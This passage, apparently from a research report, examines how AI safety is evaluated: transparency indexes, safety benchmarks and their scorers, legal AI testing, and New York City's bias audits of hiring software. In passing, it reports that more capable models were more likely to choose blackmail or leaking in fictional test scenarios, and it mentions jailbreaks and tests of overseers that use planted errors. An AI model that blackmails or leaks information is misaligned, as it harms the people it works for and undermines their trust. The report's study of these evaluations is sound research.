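Some features of oversight were better documented than benchmark results. Developers of 20 agents described a way for the user to pause or stop the agent, and 16 agents showed users at least a summary of their reasoning. But confirming that a stop button exists doesn't show whether anyone would press it in time. With Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, the user can't easily step in until the agent has finished. Monitoring was patchier, and for 12 agents the researchers found no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice when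 the user reached a limit.

Companies that sell agents to other businesses tend to present safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, advertises recognised security and privacy standards for its Breeze agents and says that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into the system, but it publishes neither the method nor the results of that test. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, agents for businesses had the largest share of empty safety fields, 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. A buyer can quickly check a security certificate and might take it as evidence that the agent itself behaves safely. This would be a clear case of legibility bias, but the index covers only what developers publish, not how buyers interpret it.

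They also relied on public information and did not test the agents themselves. An empty field means only that they found no public information, so the developer may still have run a careful evaluation and kept it private.

### Training compute as a test of secrecy

Developers can leave out even information that is easy to read. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, fits on one line and anyone can compare it across models. Yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only two of 13 companies, IBM and Writer, published it for their final training run.

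The index covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products depend on. Wan and colleagues listed 100 kinds of information about a company's flagship model, the model's use and the company's policies, and gave each company one point for each kind it had disclosed. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table lists some of the results.

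| Information disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability test results at release | 12 |
| Who provided the computing hardware | 9 |
| A list of the risks considered | 9 |
| A list of measures to reduce risk, built in after initial training | 8 |
| A detailed description of the architecture | 5 |
| Risk test results at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the risk measures work | 3 |
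| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Secrecy explains the compute result much better than legibility does. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their investment in computing as a competitive advantage, and note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers who disclose the least about it. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because a company that lacked a figure could generally still get the point by saying so and naming whoever held it. AI21 Labs published its training compute for the 2024 index, 6 × 10²³ operations, but not for its 2025 model.

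Disclosure of architecture is also uneven. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. So although architecture appears on nearly all of the 100 Hugging Face cards, some of the companies whose models matter most disclose little about it. An elegant design probably wouldn't sway an evaluator who has only those companies' public documents.

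Capability tests and risk tests both tend to produce scores, which readers can take in about equally fast. Yet in the table, 12 companies published capability results at release and only four published risk results. Legibility alone doesn't explain that gap. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, since capability results help to sell a model while risk results could encourage lawsuits. Self-interest would also explain why companies don't disclose their compute, which legibility alone doesn't explain either.

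The figures on risk measures are more ambiguous. Eight companies listed the measures they had built into their models, but only three published evidence of how well those measures work. The hospital vendor's promise of monitoring differs from a test with dummy letters in the same way. A list is easier to read than an evaluation, but it also costs less to produce and is less likely to embarrass anyone, so legibility, cost and self-interest could each explain the gap.

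The need for secrecy does not fully explain what companies withhold. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, a highly sensitive subject. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM disclosed everything the researchers asked about its data, computing and costs. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, so it may have had less to protect than a company at the frontier. Both indexes cover only public information, so they cannot show what else companies would disclose under a non-disclosure agreement.

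The compute result also does not show how evaluators behave, since an evaluator who did obtain the figure could still give it too much weight.

### Disclosure scores as proxies

An index that counts disclosures is itself a legible proxy. Scores such as 95 and 14 are easy to compare, but they don't measure how safe a model is. The index gives one point for publishing a change log, which all 13 companies received, and the same for publishing the results of risk tests before release.

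Some hard-to-read properties are missing from the index. Seven of its indicators concern post-deployment monitoring, and companies averaged 43% on them, compared with 26% on those for computing. These seven cover matters such as rewards for reporting flaws, disclosure of security incidents and ways for users to give feedback. None of the index's 100 indicators covers what share of a model's activity the company monitors, or how often its monitoring catches a planted problem. The closest one covers statistics on how often the company enforces its usage rules. A company could therefore get full marks for post-deployment monitoring without revealing anything about how much activity it monitors.

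The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score and invited a response. These exchanges raised scores by 9.71 points on average and added 19 to AI21 Labs' total. Scores are also difficult to compare between years. The average score has fallen 17 points since 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page. However, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several of the others stricter. Some disclosure did decline, as AI21 Labs' compute figure shows, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%.

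A second scorecard rates xAI much higher. Mamirov and colleagues had language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI scored about 80%, in the same group as Anthropic and Microsoft. Some of the gap between 80% and 14 out of 100 may be real improvement, because Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues used documents as recent as those for Grok 4.1. The scoring rules also matter. Mamirov and colleagues give safety evaluations and critical risks 45% of the total weight, and hardware, software and energy use only 5% between them, so a company loses very few points for withholding its training compute.

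Weighting the fields by importance is a sensible response to the problem of the change log, and it made the gap in documentation of deceptive behaviour easy to see. That documentation was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available. But the graders were still judging how detailed a document was, so a company could earn full marks with a detailed account of a bad test.

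Judging quality directly takes more work. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to grade the documents in which AI companies explain how they will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators as guidance. Applying it takes a good deal of judgement, and Alaga and colleagues asked for indicators that are easier to assess. Such indicators would help because if two careful graders give the same framework a B and an E, the company can dismiss both grades. But graders may end up checking whether a framework has the expected sections, because that is easier to agree on than whether the framework would work.

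Some indicators would be both easy to compare and closely related to what matters, such as the share of planted errors that a company's overseers catch. But the company would have to test its overseers this way before it could publish the number.

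## Safety benchmark scores as grounds for deployment

Developers routinely cite benchmark scores in their system cards to show that a model resists harmful requests. To produce a score, researchers write a set of prompts, a model answers them, a scorer marks each answer, and a program averages the marks. The score might show, for example, that the model gave unsafe answers to 21% of the prompts, but that figure depends on judgements people made at every step.

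### Judgement at each step

Whoever writes a safety benchmark's prompts decides which harms to test and what a harmful request looks like. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that HarmEval's developers used a toxicity classifier to select harmful requests for the benchmark. The classifier favoured offensive wording over requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer, which made the answers harder to score consistently.

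A model's safety score also depends on how researchers put the questions. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Without the answer options, scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the higher scores don't show that the models behaved more safely. Products also run models inside scaffolds, software that can split up a task and pass the pieces to the model. With one kind of scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A score for the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a product built on it will behave.

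The scorer is often another language model with written instructions, and it needs a rule for what counts as unsafe. A strict rule might count anything short of a refusal as unsafe, while a lenient one counts only answers that would help somebody do harm.

An average score can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated.

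Some formulas even reward a model for exercising no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

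F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A hospital that chose monitoring software by its F1 score could end up with a program that flags every letter.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. The team searched preprints and the proceedings of machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for the word "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws). After discarding irrelevant papers, they coded the benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and coded 50 more to make sure. A second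 team member checked the coding of each benchmark.

They concluded that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for predefined, known risks. For example, a benchmark might give a model a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Another 33 benchmarks search for new forms of a familiar risk. Five cover problems that machine learning researchers understand well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

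Testing for known risks is a sensible place to start, and a hospital would want it done. But a reader may mistake a pass on known risks for safety in general, and only 72 of the benchmarks list the risks they don't cover. The 81% figure also describes these 210 benchmarks and not necessarily others, because coding stopped when no new patterns appeared. That method is good for finding the kinds of flaw that exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample.

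Yu and colleagues suspect something close to legibility bias. They describe current prompts as optimised for ease of measurement, and worry that legible metrics satisfy many interested parties while neglecting what matters most to the people affected. Their counts don't establish this, because nobody can write a fixed prompt for a failure that nobody has thought of, and so much of the imbalance is inherent to benchmarks. The scarcity of tests for well-understood problems would be better evidence of bias, since the difficulty of writing tests can't explain it. But the review's search terms didn't include "robustness" or "distribution shift", the usual names for some of those problems, so it could have missed benchmarks that cover them.

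The review's second main criticism is that benchmarks measure risk crudely. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which counts a mildly rude answer and a workable plan for violence as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

The third criticism is that the benchmarks rely on chains of proxies. Researchers turn an idea such as "toxicity" into prompts, the prompts into answers, and the answers into a number, and each conversion can lose part of the original idea. Halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users. Also, 143 of the benchmarks use single exchanges. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that an attacker can spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages, and that testing one message at a time won't catch this.

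### Five scorers marking the same answers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell set out to measure how much a score depends on the prompts and how much on the scorer. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies, and paired each benchmark's prompts with every scorer, making 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three variants altered to stop them refusing requests, and six popular adaptations, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

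The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | An answer that largely complies with a request the policies forbid | 29% |
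| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | 12% |

Readers would think these models hopelessly unsafe if they saw only the first row, but might think them fairly good if they saw only the last.

Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. The gap was narrower for the standard chat models. Still, both effects are large, and a reader who knows only the benchmark's name can't correct for either.

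Rankings were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which did not distinguish well between models, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, ranged over nine places, and Meditron3, a medical model, over six. The choice of benchmark therefore matters most when buyers are comparing middling models, which is also when they most need help.

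Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud (average correlation 0.84), but not for political campaigning (0.37) or privacy (0.29). The scorers often disagreed about answers that explained a harmful practice without giving instructions, such as a description of how people use security cameras to gather private information. It is unclear whether such answers are unsafe, and a more precise average wouldn't settle the question.

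### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, but others showed no such link or an inverse one. In the table, a higher score always means a safer result.

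| Benchmark | Property tested | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

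Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They say Google DeepMind did this by reporting results on one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark. BBQ's creators had included that part as a plain test of question answering, for comparison.

This objection is stronger against claims about research progress than against using a score to decide on deployment. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, a hospital that uses one benefits whatever the cause. But the hospital would be wrong to treat a high TruthfulQA score as evidence about misuse, because the models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to know more about biological weapons.

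Later work suggests that the link with capability depends heavily on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared the R-Judge scores of models from 2024 and 2025 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Models with higher MMLU scores were also somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improve together only to some extent.

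Wang and colleagues also warn against reading much into small samples. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between clearing safe records on R-Judge and refraining from harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Results for the same 18 models show why a buyer can't substitute one safety benchmark for another. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge as safe. It was also second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it had to read. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets some credit for safety. This may partly explain why such a small model scored so well.

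### From a score to a decision

Approving a system means predicting how it will behave in use, as Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A benchmark score measures how the system behaved on the test, and a precise score doesn't make that prediction equally precise.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 300 of 1,000 prompts. The usual margin of error on that 30% is about three percentage points, but it accounts only for which prompts happened to be on the test. If the true rates of comparable models have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reviewer who counts only this error will calculate a shrinkage factor of 0.98 and take the score almost at face value. Adding the 15.5 points of variation between scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found lowers the factor to 0.29. That variation could well be smaller for a frontier model, since all 13 models in their study were open and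 some had no working safeguards.

A scorer's harshness matters less when a reviewer compares models that the same scorer marked, because it affects every score and partly cancels out. But someone deciding whether a single system is safe enough has no such comparison to make, so benchmarks are better suited to choosing between products than to approving one.

A benchmark score, even an accurate one, doesn't measure how often the tested situation arises in use. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of one benchmark's prompts for sexual content and 84.7% of those involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how common the category was in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated about 10.3 failures per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence or extremism, more than an eightfold difference despite the similar scores. These estimates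 assume that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, which they may not.

Estimating harm from failure rates requires even rougher numbers. For copyright, Yu and colleagues combined a benchmark failure rate of about 0.6% with estimates of how often users attempt jailbreaks, how often anyone enforces a claim, and how much a claim costs. They arrived at a liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They rounded the 0.6% to 1% because they knew the other quantities only to the nearest power of ten, so the decimal place in the benchmark score had no effect on the estimate.

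These studies test benchmarks but do not examine how people decide on releases. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, independent auditors use benchmark results in their deployment recommendations, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. They add that such rules often do not specify what makes an evaluation valid, so developers have considerable freedom to choose prompts, scorers and thresholds.

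A score's appearance in a system card is weak evidence that the score decided the release. Companies publish other evidence alongside it. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI also described attempts by outside organisations to provoke harmful behaviour. To show that a score decided a release, researchers would need to know what pass mark the company had set in advance, what else it considered, and whether a failing score would have stopped the release.

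One combined safety score would be a weak basis for releasing a model. Gringras estimated how reliably a composite of four benchmarks separates safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that this interval is too wide to support a decision about release. It is also too wide to support Khan and Hadfield-Menell's citation of the work as finding almost no agreement across benchmarks.

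### The case for more benchmarking

In law, the problem may be too few benchmarks. Guha and colleagues at Stanford call a field legible if benchmark results for its commonly used products are public, and argue that legal AI is illegible. Companies sell lawyers research tools that answer questions in plain language, but little public information exists about how often the tools invent cases or misread real ones. Researchers have documented more than 120 legal cases involving citations or law fabricated by AI.

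Testing has already revealed this property at least once. Thomson Reuters had promoted a research tool as avoiding such inventions, until academics tested it and found them in 33% of its answers. The company then published its internal error rate, 10%, for the first time. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the rate in ordinary use, because the company didn't release its test questions. But lawyers now know that the rate isn't zero, and those who have to check every citation anyway may not need to know much more.

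The same freedom to choose a test lets a vendor make a product look good. Paxton AI, another legal technology company, announced accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford benchmark. The task was to spot whether one case explicitly overruled another, and Guha and colleagues say that simple programs that only check which words appear score almost perfectly on it. A lawyer who saw the 94% without knowing anything about the task would be worse informed than one who saw no figure.

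Their best example of benchmarking that works is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's testing of face recognition, which began in 1994. The institute has no product to sell, and it repeats the tests as the technology changes. It keeps the test images private so that vendors can't train on them. Buyers can look up how well a system does on particular groups of people. Few other bodies could do the same for law, because vendors want flattering results, law firms have reason to hide their findings from competitors, and academics often lack money and access to the products.

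A benchmark's independence isn't enough if people can't agree on the right answers. Invented citations are a good subject for a benchmark because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support this, since their benchmarks agreed far more about fraud than about privacy. A privacy benchmark might mostly reflect its designers' opinions while making the subject look settled.

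By this standard, oversight is a better candidate than it first appears, because whoever plants the dummy letters knows which ones the staff should catch. But the result would apply to only one hospital. Guha and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with eviction law, which varies so much that a full benchmark might have to cover every county, every year. A public body could standardise how hospitals plant the errors and report the catch rate, but each hospital would have to repeat the test whenever its staff or software changed.

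## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish the results of a standard bias test every year for some of the hiring software they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of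 unlawful use is a separate violation.

New York City's law on hiring software was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

### The impact ratio

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the formula is:

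impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and warrants investigation.

Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so no audit result makes a tool illegal to use under the law. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

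A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool works. Software that ignored the applications and selected people at random, giving everyone a 35% chance, would have an expected selection rate of 35% for both men and women. The ratio of those rates is 0.35 ÷ 0.35 = 1, a perfect result. Real audits of this tool would usually find a slightly lower ratio, because the two groups' rates would differ by chance and the formula divides the lower rate by the higher one.

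Small numbers can make the ratio misleading in the other direction. With 100 men and 100 women, the random tool's ratio would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time by chance, so the 0.75 in the first example is weak evidence of discrimination. A worked example in the city's rules has the same problem. Of about 2,600 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.789. This is the only ratio in the example below 0.8, and selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids false alarms but means that nobody has to report how the tool treats the smallest groups.

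### Tools that give scores

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median score of all candidates, then divides each share by the highest share to get the group's impact ratio.

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object that this test checks for bias at only one point on the scale, the median. They work for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits. In one of their examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, but their standard deviations are 2 and 18. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. But if an employer interviewed only people scoring above 60, it would interview 29% of the more varied group and practically nobody from the other.

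The example is extreme, so the researchers also looked at real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers compared the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's cut-off for ethnicity and gender, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, one ratio was below 0.8 and the other wasn't.

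| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The official measure missed a disparity in three comparisons and falsely indicated one in another. The first miss is trivial, since 0.800 and 0.786 are nearly the same, but the other two are more serious. The measures agreed in the remaining 16 of the 20 comparisons, but the company had chosen a cut-off close to the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could see much larger differences.

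Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. If the employer's cut-off is known, they consider it better to calculate the ratio there. That ratio would be as easy to read as the official measure and more relevant, although an audit that pools data from several employers might need a ratio for each employer's cut-off.

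### What the audit leaves out

The required categories come from a federal form on which employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff, so an audit can follow New York's rules exactly without checking for bias by age or disability. According to *Null Compliance*, the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

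Legibility bias doesn't explain well why the audits omit age. An impact ratio for people over 50 is as easy to read as one for women, so the drafters more likely borrowed a list of categories that employers already used. Legibility bias better explains the omission of disability, which takes many forms and which applicants may not disclose.

The audit also doesn't have to test validity, meaning whether the tool's scores predict who will do the job well, although that prediction is the reason for using the tool. Filippi and colleagues point out that auditors need the right answers to measure a tool's performance, and they usually don't have them. An employer can eventually see how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Validity is therefore harder to assess than an impact ratio.

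If an applicant's sex or ethnicity is missing, the auditor may not infer it and must also exclude that person from the corresponding ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that this can leave too little usable data even when a tool has assessed many people. Auditors may then use test data, such as made-up applications, but the rules give little guidance on how to create it, and different methods could give very different results. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems encountered in building software to automate the audits.

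The most important gap may be that an audit can leave out the human decisions made with the tool. Cen and Alur say the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. A tool could recommend men and women at equal rates to a recruiter who then calls mostly men, and an audit of the tool alone would miss this. Employers also don't have to publish impact ratios for hiring without the tool, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a human reviewer would be fairer. The audit reports often don't explain that a lower ratio is worse.

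### A broader audit

One auditing firm, BABL AI, has tried to examine more than the ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out 14 criteria that the firm developed for Local Law 144. Eight concern the disparity analysis, including how the company defined a successful outcome and whether the differences are statistically significant.

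Three more criteria concern governance. The company must make a person or committee accountable for the risk of disparities, define their duties, and show that they carried them out before the audit. A more detailed requirement is that the person or committee has influence over changes to the product. The last three criteria require a completed risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the relevant risks of bias.

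Lam and colleagues give an example in which the risk assessment reveals that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor would then ask whether the company's impact ratio took account of this. A ratio based on everyone the tool listed might look fine even if one group mostly appeared on page four.

Auditors can evidently examine governance through documents and interviews, so it isn't too obscure to assess. But Lam and colleagues don't test whether these audits find more problems than ordinary ones, and a firm that sells audits has an interest in making them broader. Their method also relies on the audited company to run its own tests, and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that this keeps the auditor at a critical distance, but accept that direct testing may better prevent rubber-stamping.

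None of the 14 criteria covers whether the tool picks good workers, so even a broader audit can pass hiring software that doesn't do its job. A company could in principle meet all 14 with an accountable committee, a careful risk assessment and a tool that chooses at random.

### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

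The researchers don't claim that these figures show mass law-breaking. Some of the employers may not have used hiring software, and 124 had no job openings in the city at the time. Others may have sent their notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law.

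The main reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the software's score a weight of 30% and two other criteria 35% each needs no audit, but it would need one if it weighted the score at 40% and the other criteria at 30% each. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

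The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of that rule, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

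Employers have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.7 could help somebody sue them for discrimination, while *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year. A regulator who judged the market by the published ratios would probably think it fairer than it is, even if every ratio were correct.

Legal discretion and self-interest therefore explain the missing audits better than legibility bias does. An impact ratio is about as legible as a property can be, and most of the employers still published none. But whether an employer must produce a ratio depends on how much its recruiters rely on the software, which is much less legible, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's own assessment. The drafters may have shown legibility bias by requiring a precise number but letting employers decide whether they have to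 publish it. Regulators commonly let companies work out whether a rule applies to them, though, so this could equally be ordinary practice.

### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

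Those 17 are only potential violations, and several could involve the same company. The gap is still hard to explain by legibility bias, because the department missed problems in documents that anyone could read online. Legibility bias would lead officials to check those documents carefully and neglect what happens inside the companies. The comptroller blamed poor procedure. DLA Piper reports that officials had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

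The department also depended on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers an employer's software, so they would have had trouble making a well-founded complaint anyway. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper reports that these include training staff, routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools. Interviews and demonstrations could show how recruiters use a score, information that the published ratios don't contain.

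WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could cover effects that an impact ratio leaves out.

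Amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Under this prohibition, a bad result can in principle stop an employer from using a tool, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires only that the employer publish the result.

### Do people follow the size of a disparity?

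One might expect a published ratio to direct attention to the tools with the largest disparities. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prioritise this way, using everyday decisions by AI agents instead of hiring software. They had a language model play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters in each group, and gave every character the same choice. They measured disparity as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares choosing an option. In one case, 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with 100% of every other political group, a disparity of 75 percentage points.

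Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, picking the one they thought more deserved a review for bias. For each case, they saw a short description of the largest difference between groups. The correlation between the size of the disparity and the priority people gave the case was 0.26 for political views, but only 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity.

So a larger measured disparity did not reliably attract more concern, which counts against the idea that people just follow the biggest number. But the test was limited because the researchers kept only cases with statistically significant disparities, and with 20 characters in a group, a gap has to be fairly large to be significant. Participants therefore never compared a large disparity with a trivial one, and the researchers had told them that every difference was significant. Individual judgements were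 also very noisy. When people saw the same pair again, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance.

Two other features did predict priority. People were more concerned about high-stakes decisions, with stakes scored separately by two raters, and about cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The effect of unanimity held even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the disparity. Unanimous cases may have raised more concern because "all of them" is easier to interpret than a gap of 45 points. The experiment can't confirm or rule this out because the researchers did not present the same disparity in different ways.

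People's explanations suggest another reason why size mattered so little for race. Many objected to race affecting the decision at all, and on that view a small gap is wrong for the same reason as a large one. Participants also tended to pass over differences they found realistic, sometimes because they matched their own stereotypes. In one case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, yet the case ranked 276th of 306. One participant called the behaviour "actually" believable.

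## The audit standard for DNA analysis software

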